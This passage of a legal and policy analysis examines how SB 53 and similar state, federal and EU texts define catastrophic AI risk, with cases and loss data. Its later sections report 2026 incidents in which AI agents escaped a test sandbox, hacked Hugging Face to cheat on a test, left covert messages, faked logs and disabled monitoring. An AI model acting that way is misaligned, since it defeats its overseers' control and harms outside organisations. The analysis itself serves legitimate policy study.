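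SB 53 has no crime of gross negligence, so the crash could count only if the software had evaded its users' control. The pilots corrected it more than twenty times and it kept starting again, which is more than disobedience. But it probably did not evade their control, because two cockpit switches would have cut it off, the crew of the aircraft's previous flight had used them, and the software did not prevent these pilots from doing the same. That is a fine distinction to rely on in a case with 189 deaths, and a different court might not draw it.

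On August 1, 2012, old code on a server at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission put the loss at more than $460 million, which is below both bills' thresholds. In 2024 dollars, the loss was roughly $630 million, enough to meet the threshold in SB 1047 but not the one in SB 53.

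Some of Knight's loss might not count anyway, because SB 53 excludes losses in the value of equity. Knight bought shares at prices its own orders had pushed up and then had to sell them for less.

Whether Knight's software "evaded control" depends on how broadly the phrase is read. Knight's staff spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause, and at one point they made things worse by removing the new code from the servers that were working properly. They lost control because they did not understand what the software was doing. It did not hide from them or resist being switched off, so it did not evade control on the narrow reading. On the broad reading, an AI model that failed in the same way would satisfy this pathway, and only the dollar threshold would exclude the loss.

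### Where the expected pattern fails

The harm pathways, as legislators wrote them, probably exclude most accidents. Few weapons attacks are likely to remain, because there have been few of any size. The pathways probably exclude far fewer billion-dollar cyberattacks and thefts, because the statutes list those harms.

The accidents mostly fit the pattern that the harm pathway decides which events count as catastrophic. None of the three clearly qualifies under either definition, although the Lion Air crash, the deadliest event in the table, comes close. The weapons attacks also fit, except for the anthrax letters, which don't qualify because they caused too few casualties, not because of their pathway.

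The prediction about cyberattacks and thefts holds only if a model acts alone, in which case neither list of pathways excludes any of the four attacks. But people ran all four of the real attacks. If a model had only helped them, SB 53's pathways would exclude all four, while SB 1047's would exclude Jaguar Land Rover and Bybit but not the other two. So if models merely helped people do what they already do, SB 53 would exclude familiar attacks even more reliably than it excludes accidents.

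### Larger counts of expensive attacks

Two systematic counts give a better idea of how common these losses are. Johansmeyer looked for cyber events since 1998 that had many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. He collected 93 estimates from 20 public sources and settled on one figure for each event, partly by averaging and partly by judging which source was most credible. He found 24 events and says that 22 of them reach $1 billion. SB 53 requires more than $1 billion, and 20 events meet that test, because his table puts the attacks on the file-transfer program MOVEit and the car-dealer software company CDK at exactly $1 billion.

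He admits that his data are weak. Many of the estimates come from magazine lists of the worst computer viruses, and ten events have only one estimate or several identical ones. For MOVEit, he settled on $1 billion although the insurers he asked all thought the loss was smaller. He also measures economic loss, so probably fewer than 20 events would reach $1 billion in property losses alone.

However, he leaves out attacks on a single victim, such as those on Jaguar Land Rover and the credit bureau Equifax. The Loop's *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes* puts Equifax's loss at $1.4 billion.

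Beyer analysed 218 cryptocurrency incidents between January 2022 and March 2026, with total losses of $7.76 billion. He took them from a specialist news site's archive and removed frauds by a project's own founders and entries where the reported amount was not really a theft. Only the Bybit incident exceeded $1 billion. Ronin, at $624 million, and BNB Bridge, at $586 million, were the only others above $500 million.

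A later dataset looks similar. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (2026) covers 135 incidents from the first half of 2026. The largest loss was $292 million, and the median was $413,000.

With these counts it is possible to estimate how much the pathways remove once a loss has reached the figure:

| Losses that reach the figure | Number | Left if a model acts alone | Left if people direct it |
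|---|---|---|---|
| Johansmeyer's events, SB 53 | 20 | 19 | 0 |
| Beyer's incidents, SB 53 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Johansmeyer's events, SB 1047 | At least 24 | At least 23 | Those that hit critical infrastructure |
| Beyer's incidents, SB 1047 | 3 | 3 | Probably 0 |

Only the CrowdStrike outage drops out of Johansmeyer's list when a model acts alone. These numbers are upper limits for SB 53, because its single-incident rule would exclude some of the other events, such as Zeus, a program that many different gangs used to rob bank accounts over several years. The estimate covers only cyberattacks and theft, not weapons or software that evades control.

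When a model acts alone, the pathways exclude only about one in twenty of the large cyber losses, as expected for a list made up mostly of cyberattacks.

The pathways exclude some of the largest losses in cryptocurrency. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, separate ten "systemic failures", which cost $61.8 billion, from 601 technical exploits, which cost $9.6 billion. The collapse of the currency Terra accounted for about $40 billion of the systemic failures, and the pathways exclude it because the collapse of a badly designed currency is neither an attack nor a theft. It is less clear whether they exclude the losses from FTX, an exchange on the same list, because its founder went to prison for fraud.

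Cyberattacks also cause losses of $1 billion less often than the objection suggests. Only four of Johansmeyer's events since 2010 exceed $1 billion, and one of those, the CrowdStrike outage, was not an attack. Adding Equifax, Jaguar Land Rover and Bybit to the other three gives six attacks or thefts in about sixteen years. There may be others with a single victim, but nothing here suggests that they happen every month.

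Natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024 by the estimate Johansmeyer uses in his article, compared with about $130 billion for the worst year of cyber losses. In his slides, *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (2026), he adds that insurers count about 70 property catastrophes a year in the United States alone, most of them fairly small. A $1 billion loss probably sounds routine because storms and floods cause so many losses, but the pathways exclude every storm.

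### If no person had run the attack

Supporters of these laws can reply that a billion-dollar attack by an unsupervised model would be alarming because the attacker would be new, even though people have already carried out attacks of that size.

Some evidence for this comes from who causes the largest losses. Cyentia's *IRIS2020 Xtreme*, a study of 103 extreme cyber losses over five years, attributed one in five to attackers with links to a government, and those attackers caused 43 percent of the total cost. American authorities also blame governments for NotPetya and Bybit. A model that could cause such losses without human direction would have an ability that has mostly belonged to a few states, and anyone with enough computers could run many copies of it.

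The size of a loss is a poor measure of the attacker's ability. In Beyer's data on phishing and similar deceptions, the average loss was $126 million but the median was only $6.5 million, and the $1.4 billion theft from Bybit accounts for most of the gap. A model that stole $6.5 million by itself might be as capable as one that stole $1.4 billion, and should worry people nearly as much.

So the reply defends the human oversight condition well, but it does little to justify the dollar figure. If what matters is that a model attacked someone by itself, $1 billion seems too high. A supporter could make a different, reasonable argument that the figure is there only to limit the law to the worst outcomes.

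The reply is also much weaker for accidents. If an unsupervised model lost $1 billion through bad trades, the loss would be a larger version of Knight Capital's and would mainly worry the firm's owners. The reply also doesn't account for attacks that people direct. If a small gang could use a model to carry out an attack that required a military service in 2017, that would be alarming too, but SB 53 would not count it.

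## The list in New York and Illinois in 2026, and lists with other figures or none

New York and Illinois adopted SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk nearly word for word within ten months of the bill's signing. Other drafters used similar lists for other purposes, such as shielding developers from lawsuits or limiting the government's power to stop a model. A comparable list in Europe has no figure.

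### What New York gave up and what it got

Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would then rewrite it. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), her opening proposal was almost a copy of SB 53, and legislators negotiated to restore a few stronger provisions. The amending bill, which did not restore the legislators' own definition, passed the Senate 58 to 1 in January. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026).

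The amendment in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the entire earlier article, including the term "critical harm". The new definition counts death or serious injury to "more than fifty people", where the old one required at least 100.

The biggest cut was the broad clause on crime, which could cover even reckless or grossly negligent conduct. Its replacement covers cyberattacks and "the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft, including theft by false pretense".

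The main addition is evasion of control, which applies even when people are supervising the model. The cyberattack item adds less, because an attack by an unsupervised model would usually have been a crime under the old clause. Harm from weapons also became easier to count, because the new text drops the old text's extra conditions for harm that a person inflicts and requires only a material contribution by the developer.

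| Worst foreseeable outcome | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use a model's expert help to make a nerve agent that kills 70 | Outside | Inside |
| An unsupervised model deliberately burns down $2 billion of empty warehouses | Inside | Outside |
| A model evades its users' control while they try to stop it, and 150 people die | Probably outside | Inside |
| A hacker directs a model through an attack on hospitals that kills 5,000 | Outside | Outside |

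The definition also matters less than it did. The old act banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the new article has no such ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In New York, as in California, the definition now mostly determines which risks developers have to assess and report.

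### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) describes a law much like California's SB 53, under which companies must publish how they handle catastrophic risk. The version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines catastrophic risk with the same two figures, pathways and exclusions as California's law.

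Illinois attached more requirements to the list, though. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports. Those rules are about catastrophic risk, so the list also determines much of what the auditor looks at. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, as in New York, while California gives them 15 days.

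Both states also fixed a gap in SB 53, whose yearly review leaves out the definition of catastrophic risk. New York officials must publish a report every year from 2028 that includes any updates they recommend to the act, and Illinois officials must do the same from 2029. In these reports, officials could recommend a different figure or another pathway. Neither state adjusts the $1 billion for inflation.

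### The same crimes under three criminal laws

The three states list the same four crimes but define them differently, most clearly in the case of assault. In California, assault is roughly an attempt to injure someone violently. New York's penal law also treats recklessly causing a physical injury as third-degree assault. In Illinois, assault means knowingly making someone fear that they are about to be struck or hurt. Actually hurting them is battery, a separate crime that is not on the list.

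In an unsupervised version of the earlier grid fire example, a model keeps a worn power line live despite repeated warnings, and 80 people die. In California the fire probably doesn't count, because the obvious crime is manslaughter. In New York, a human operator who knew of the danger and ignored it would have recklessly injured people, which is assault. The fire would therefore satisfy a pathway, and 80 deaths exceed the threshold. In Illinois the fire probably wouldn't count, unless the model's logs showed the kind of knowledge that makes a killing murder.

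So New York may have let back in, through one word, some of the reckless accidents that it removed with the old crime clause.

A court could avoid this result by giving the four words their general meaning instead of the local one. There is a decent argument for this, since New York's penal law calls theft "larceny" and treats extortion as a form of it, so at least two of the four words cannot be the names of New York offences. The legislature was also trying to match California. However, the statutory test is whether the conduct "would constitute the crime of" assault, and it would be strange to apply that test without looking at how the crime is defined. The general meaning seems more likely to be right, but if the local meaning applies, New York's list excludes noticeably fewer accidents than California's.

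### A list that limits lawsuits

State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a very different Illinois bill, SB 3444, in February 2026. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported it. Under the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it meets two conditions:

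1. It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
2. It published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol before releasing the model.

Critical harm here means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages to rights in property. The harm must occur through a CBRN weapon, or through a model's conduct "with no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or negligence if a person did it.

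The bill therefore protects the developer only against claims for harms on the list, and victims of any other harm can sue under ordinary law. Suppose the badly designed aircraft had carried 150 people. The victims' families could still sue the developer because engineers supervised the model's work. If the manufacturer had let the model work alone, and such carelessness by a human designer would have been a crime, the developer might be immune. Narrowing this list would expose the developer to more claims, whereas narrowing the list in SB 53 would leave developers fewer risks to assess.

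SB 3444 accepts ordinary negligence, where New York's original text required at least gross negligence. Here the extra breadth favours developers.

Under SB 3444, victims' families can sue if a model causes 99 deaths, but they may not be able to if it causes 100. Someone who thinks 50 or 100 casualties is the scale of an ordinary accident therefore has a stronger complaint against SB 3444 than against SB 53, because calling an accident a catastrophe under SB 3444 can mean that nobody pays damages. The harm pathways do little to exclude accidents, since a crime of negligence can be an accident.

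The bill stalled. It missed a series of committee deadlines and went back to the Assignments committee on May 22, according to the legislature's record (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

### The versions in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its definition of catastrophic risk largely matched the states', according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. They then split the draft into separate bills, and its safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan's office said the bill would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, so its wording could replace theirs.

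The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the figures of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion but changes the weapons pathway. It adds a "cyber weapon" to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available".

The first change could matter a great deal because the weapons pathway has no condition about supervision. A model's help with an attack like NotPetya would probably count as help with a cyber weapon even if military officers directed the model. The federal bill might also cover many of the other billion-dollar cyber events that SB 53 excludes when people are in charge. The number is uncertain because the bill does not define "cyber weapon". A program that destroys data across a continent surely is one, but a tool for stealing passwords may not be.

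This makes the federal list better at catching what worries people about AI and hacking, and worse at excluding familiar losses.

The second change is harder to assess. Custom-written code is never publicly available in exactly the same form, even if any competent programmer could have produced it, so quite trivial help would qualify if a court looked for an exact match. A court could instead ask whether help of that kind was available anywhere, and the bill's exclusion for public information "in a substantially similar form" favours this reading.

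The FRONTIER Act also puts a comma between "property" and "arising from a single incident". Courts often take such a comma as a sign that the phrase applies to everything before it. That reading clears up the ambiguity in SB 53's grammar, because the casualties then have to come through a pathway as well.

By December, Trahan was reworking the bill to override only less strict state laws, according to a Politico report described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Strictness could be hard to compare if one law has a broader list and another has stronger duties.

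Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has circulated its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing another Politico report, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block the model.

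The same figures in Anthropic's draft bill have drawn the opposite complaint. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* calls them high standards, and Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls the proposal lax and its conditions narrow. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

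The list may be the more serious limit. According to Politico, the draft mentions only biological weapons, so a model that would help terrorists make a nerve agent could stay on the market no matter how many people they might kill.

Whether a figure looks too low or too high depends on what the definition controls:

| Text | What the definition controls | Effect of a lower figure |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, the amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | Risks that developers must assess and report | More duties for developers |
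| SB 3444 | Harms that developers can't be sued for | More protection for developers |
| Anthropic's draft | Risks that let a judge halt a model | More power for the government |

### The European list without a figure

SB 3444 would have let developers meet its publication requirements partly by agreeing to follow the safety rules adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act. That article is the basis for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the act.

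The Code's safety chapter lists four kinds of "systemic risk": CBRN attacks and accidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people. It gives no number of casualties or sum of money. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, so the list is open. The Code covers a model that enables an attack, even if a person directs every step.

The drafters still took size into account, but they described it in words rather than figures. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the European market and be able to spread at scale, and the Code's item on cyberattacks refers to large-scale ones. Each developer then decides how much risk it will accept and must justify that decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

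A list can evidently do without a figure if something else excludes trivial cases, but nothing else in SB 53 does. Without its figures, a model that stole $40 from one bank account without human supervision would be a catastrophic risk. The weapons pathway is an exception, because hardly any use of a CBRN weapon is trivial. If California dropped the figure for that pathway alone, the main effect would be to include attacks like the anthrax letters, which most people would want to include.

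The objection that the threshold is too low can't apply to the Code, which has no threshold. But the critics of SB 1047 and SB 53 also complained that those bills' definitions were vague, and the Code's terms "significant" and "large-scale" are much vaguer than $1 billion. A developer in California can work out that a foreseeable loss of $300 million falls outside the act. In Europe it would have to discuss with a regulator whether the loss counts. That may be tolerable where the regulator has technical staff and talks to developers regularly, but it's less attractive in a state law that an attorney general enforces in court.

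### Much higher figures

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for testing and safeguarding its models. The April 2025 version covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The casualty figure is at least twenty times higher than SB 53's, and the dollar figure at least a hundred times higher. The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

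OpenAI used the figure differently in this framework, as one of several tests for choosing which capabilities to track. For each tracked capability, the safeguards depend on what the model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, so nobody has to predict a death toll for each model.

If California kept its list and adopted OpenAI's figures, none of the nine past events in the previous section would count, unless a court treated thousands of the injuries reported in Tokyo as grave. None of the cyber events in Johansmeyer's data would count either.

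A much higher figure would lose very little coverage of biological weapons, because SB 53 is about foreseeable risks, which depend on how bad things could get. If a model can help someone make a contagious pathogen that kills 60 people, it can probably help them kill thousands. The developer would have to assess the same model for the same danger under either figure.

A list with larger figures would exclude more harms from the other pathways. Theft would hardly ever count, because no thief could take hundreds of billions of dollars from a cryptocurrency exchange that doesn't hold that much. An unsupervised model that murdered people one building at a time might never kill thousands in a single incident. Chemical weapons are somewhere in between, because an attack on a crowded subway could kill thousands but usually would not, and a developer could argue that the risk of thousands of deaths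 wasn't "material".

Higher figures would also narrow incident reporting and whistleblower protection. If a model helped with a chemical attack that killed 400 people, the developer would no longer have to report it as a catastrophic risk that had come about. An employee who warned about such an attack would be protected only if they could show a danger of thousands of casualties.

### Low and narrow, or high and broad

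Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have all chosen a low figure with a narrow list. The best argument for this is that the list excludes most ordinary accidents, so the figure can be low enough to cover the first serious attack and not only the worst one. A closed list also gives developers a limited set of dangers to test for, and testing whether a model will help with a nerve agent is much easier than testing whether it might cause any disaster at all.

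Some definitions of catastrophe outside AI legislation do not limit the cause. In the introduction to their book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and Ćirković wrote that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage would be too little for a global catastrophe, while 10 million deaths or $10 trillion would be enough. The book covers asteroids and supervolcanoes as well as AI. Congress took a similar approach in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which told federal officials to assess threats to human civilization from both nature and technology.

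A definition like this needs no pathways to answer the low-threshold objection, because nobody could call 10 million deaths an ordinary accident. It also covers disasters that the drafters did not think of. Suppose an unsupervised model running the ventilation in a vaccine laboratory accidentally releases a virus that kills 10 million people. A law about catastrophes should cover this, but SB 53 doesn't count it as a catastrophic risk, because the virus was not a weapon, the accident was neither murder nor a cyberattack, and the model did not evade anyone's control.

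But a high figure with a broad list would be hard to apply to AI developers. They would have to consider every way a general-purpose model might contribute to an enormous disaster, and most would probably conclude that no particular one was foreseeable. There would also be almost no incidents to learn from before such a disaster happened.

A legislature could keep SB 53's list at 50 casualties and $1 billion, and add a clause for harm of any kind that kills more than, say, 10,000 people. The much higher figure would exclude the aircraft crash but still cover the laboratory leak. SB 1047 had a similar catch-all clause, but its threshold was the same severity as the listed harms, so it might have covered the crash. Developers would still have to look for dangers that nobody had listed, but asking them to try seems reasonable for harm on that scale.

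## The AI incidents of 2026, where listed conduct caused no listed loss

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems with nobody directing the attacks. SB 53 lists this conduct, but no known loss came anywhere near the threshold figures. The past disasters measured above, by contrast, caused large losses but involved no frontier model.

### What the models reached

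The best documented incident is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August hearing, the models left their isolated test environment and got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems to look for the answers to the test. The paper cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

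The damage seems to have been slight. *The Courtesy Regime*, a commentary blog that relays Hugging Face's account, says the attacker read a store of 136 secret keys and an internal database. It says the only customer data the attacker touched was five datasets connected to the test, and that the attacker simulated any destructive operations rather than carrying them out. Hugging Face had some reason to reassure its customers, but also strong reason to look for damage.

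Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the infrastructure of three organisations, after a misconfigured test environment left the models able to reach the internet. The Assembly's paper mentions no damage from these incidents.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, and says Meta also disclosed unauthorised access by its systems. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal in June. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI's agents had also "interacted in unexpected ways" with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It is unclear from that wording whether the agents attacked the sites.

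### Whether the conduct was on the list

The Hugging Face intrusion was a cyberattack in any ordinary sense. The condition of "no meaningful human oversight" is harder to establish. People at OpenAI had set up the test and asked the models to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges OpenAI had assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight. If a developer proved such a claim, its model's conduct would fall outside this pathway, but oversight that misses an attack lasting several days is hardly meaningful.

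The attack also fits the control-evasion pathway, even on the narrow reading, because the models left the environment OpenAI used to contain them.

Anthropic's cases fit the cyberattack pathway better than the evasion one, because a model that uses an internet connection left open by mistake has not obviously evaded anything. If the model mistook the three organisations for practice targets, a developer could argue that a cyberattack needs a hostile purpose, though that argument is stronger for a faulty software update than for a break-in. The Medicare case would fit the cyberattack pathway if the agent broke in, but not if it only used public pages.

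The losses fall far short of SB 53's thresholds. There are no reports of deaths or injuries. Reading a database doesn't damage it, and copying a file leaves the owner with the original, so much of what happened may not be "damage to, or loss of, property". Replacing keys and checking servers costs money, but even a $10 million bill would be only one percent of the $1 billion threshold. For a health portal, the main danger is to patients' privacy, which SB 53's definition doesn't count, even if an agent copies every patient's record.

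### Evidence of a larger risk

Since SB 53 is about foreseeable risks, a harmless attack can still matter if it shows that a much worse one is likely enough.

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the July attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous. This is an allegation, and it concerns the attack, not a billion-dollar loss. But after July no developer can plausibly say that an unsupervised break-in by its own model is unforeseeable. The size of the loss remains uncertain.

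Bonta also said the attack was one of 80 known incidents, none of which seems to have reached the figure. As a rough check, suppose each incident had the same independent chance, p, of causing a loss that large. The chance of no such loss in 80 incidents is (1 − p)^80, which stays above 5 percent as long as p is below about 3.7 percent. So the record would not be very surprising even if p were 2 percent. If p were 1 percent, the next 80 incidents would have about a 55 percent chance of including at least one such loss.

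These numbers are upper bounds, not estimates. The incidents vary widely, many were probably trivial, and the real chance of a typical one causing a disaster may be tiny. But the bounds do show that 80 incidents without a disaster are weak evidence that the risk is immaterial.

The size of a loss also depends on the target. People have already caused losses of around $1 billion by attacking a medical payments company, and a model that can spend days inside one company's production systems might cause a similar loss in another's. The models at Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test and avoided breaking things, which is the best argument against this concern. According to the Assembly's paper, their techniques were also within reach of most skilled hackers, although the models worked much faster. But a model looking for test answers could still disable something important by accident,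 and the next one might not stop at simulating destructive commands.

On balance, the attack is decent evidence of a foreseeable risk, and a developer would be unwise to call that risk immaterial. Even if nobody has to report the attack, the text in AGORA requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of internal risks, normally every three months. An assessment written after July that omitted the Hugging Face incident would be hard to defend.

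### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The duty to report events is separate, and it depends on the term "critical safety incident". SB 53 lists four kinds:

| Kind of incident | Least harm required | Role of the threshold figure | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or change or theft of, a model's weights | One death or bodily injury | None | No | No |
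| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | More than 50 deaths and serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property loss | Must be met | No | No |
| Loss of control of a model | One death or bodily injury | None | No | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None | Indirect, because the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | Probably not |

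Two of the kinds require an injury, but one is enough and it need not be serious. If a frontier model running a warehouse robot escapes its operators' control and breaks a worker's wrist, the developer must report it. If hundreds of agents break into another company and hurt nobody, these two kinds don't cover it. The Medicare case also falls outside the first three kinds, unless somebody was harmed.

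Deception of the developer is therefore the kind of incident that matters most for the 2026 attacks, and it is easy to overlook. The Assembly's own paper leaves it out, describing the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damages.

The law's exclusion covers only deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test measured hacking, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply unless the test was also meant to find out whether the models would deceive OpenAI. KQED overstated the exclusion when it wrote that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

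There is some evidence of deception. Mission Local, describing an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, reports that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking a log can subvert OpenAI's monitoring even if, as OpenAI could reply, the agents were only trying to cheat on a test.

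The rest of the condition is harder to meet. The deception has to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", so the threshold figure applies here to harm that might happen. The act doesn't specify a baseline for the increase, but the natural one is the developer's last assessment. If OpenAI had not thought its agents could organise a joint attack and hide some of it, finding out that they could would be a material increase. The same conduct might demonstrate nothing new if OpenAI had already expected it, so a developer that had assessed the risk as higher might have less to report.

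A later discovery may fit this kind of incident better. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes a passage in Bonta's complaint about agents that OpenAI was using internally, outside any test. In October, OpenAI reported that these agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That ability alone is not enough, because the model must actually use deceptive techniques, and openly switching off a monitor would not be deception.

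### What the state has said, and what nobody outside can know

At the August 10 hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He was clearly right about the kinds of incident that require injury or a catastrophic loss. His claim is less certain for deception, because METR's findings about the message board and the false logs came out later that month. An OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

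Snow did not say in the answer whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it did not name OES.

**No public record shows whether OpenAI, Anthropic or anyone else has reported these events to OES.** The reports are exempt from California's public records law. CalMatters (2025) reported that OES will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly without details that companies call trade secrets. Members of the public can also file confidential reports through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. From January 2027, OES must produce a yearly summary of anonymous,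 combined information, which may give the number of incidents without identifying the companies.

The act also doesn't require developers to tell OES about events they have decided fall outside the definition. If OES has no reports on file, nothing serious may have happened, or developers may have read the definition narrowly or ignored it.

Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong, but told Mission Local in September that SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI hack. He is probably right, because SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model that acted autonomously, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if it neither hurt nor deceived anyone. But OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased, much as it could under SB 53.

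Bonta's suit relies on older law. It alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, and none of the reports by CBS News, the Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times mentions a claim under SB 53. OpenAI said in a statement to CBS News that Bonta has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If the suit succeeds, a court could order OpenAI to change its testing without deciding whether anything was a catastrophic risk.

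Several parties now want a wider reporting duty. In August, OpenAI asked for amendments to SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to work out how to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, include expanded reporting and a 48-hour deadline instead of 15 days (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Legislators could propose bills to that effect from December 7.

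### The espionage campaign of 2025

Nobody directed the 2026 attacks, so a case that Anthropic described in November 2025 is a better test of how much human involvement is "meaningful". Anthropic said that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from scouting to breaking in and what data to keep.

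Choosing a target should not by itself count as meaningful intervention, just as it does not for a criminal who gives an order and then does nothing more. But the operators in this campaign returned at the important points and could have stopped the attack at any of them. That is probably meaningful intervention, so the campaign would fall outside the autonomy pathway even though the model did nearly all the work.

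The result might change if the operators decided so little of the attack that the model was choosing what to do to each victim. SB 53 sets no percentage of decisions that operators must make for their role to count as supervision. A percentage would be a poor test, because one informed decision about whether to break into a hospital is better supervision than a thousand approvals of routine commands.

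The definition probably leaves out a government's spying on about thirty organisations but covers the conduct of agents that were cheating on a test. This makes some sense for a law about what models might do by themselves, but it is awkward for anyone who expected the list to include the most alarming uses of AI. The dollar figure would probably have excluded the spying campaign too, because spies mostly copy information without removing it.

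### Is the figure too high?

One could infer from these events that the figure is too high for the conduct that has occurred. In a 2026 press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, the California governor's office refers to "dozens of recent incidents." SB 53's findings describe incident reporting as a way for the government to respond when advanced capabilities emerge. The ability of hundreds of agents to carry out unsupervised attacks is surely such a capability, yet state officials say the act did not require a report of the best-known attack.

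The counterargument is that the dollar threshold worked as intended. Nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face, the company kept running, and calling the attack a catastrophe would make the word useless. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because a $100 million threshold would still exclude the attack, and one low enough to include it would also include many ordinary thefts and break-ins that models might commit.

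The counterargument is right about the figure but doesn't justify the reporting rule, which could use a different test. The federal FRONTIER Act defines critical safety incidents with four triggers, three of which require no harm, according to the forum post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*. California could similarly require a report whenever a model enters an outside organisation's systems without permission and without human direction. That would cover the incidents involving Hugging Face and Anthropic's three organisations, but not every case of an agent deleting the wrong test file. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also want the state to receive enough information about serious incidents, which they expect to become more frequent and more consequential.

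### Will the autonomy condition exclude less over time?

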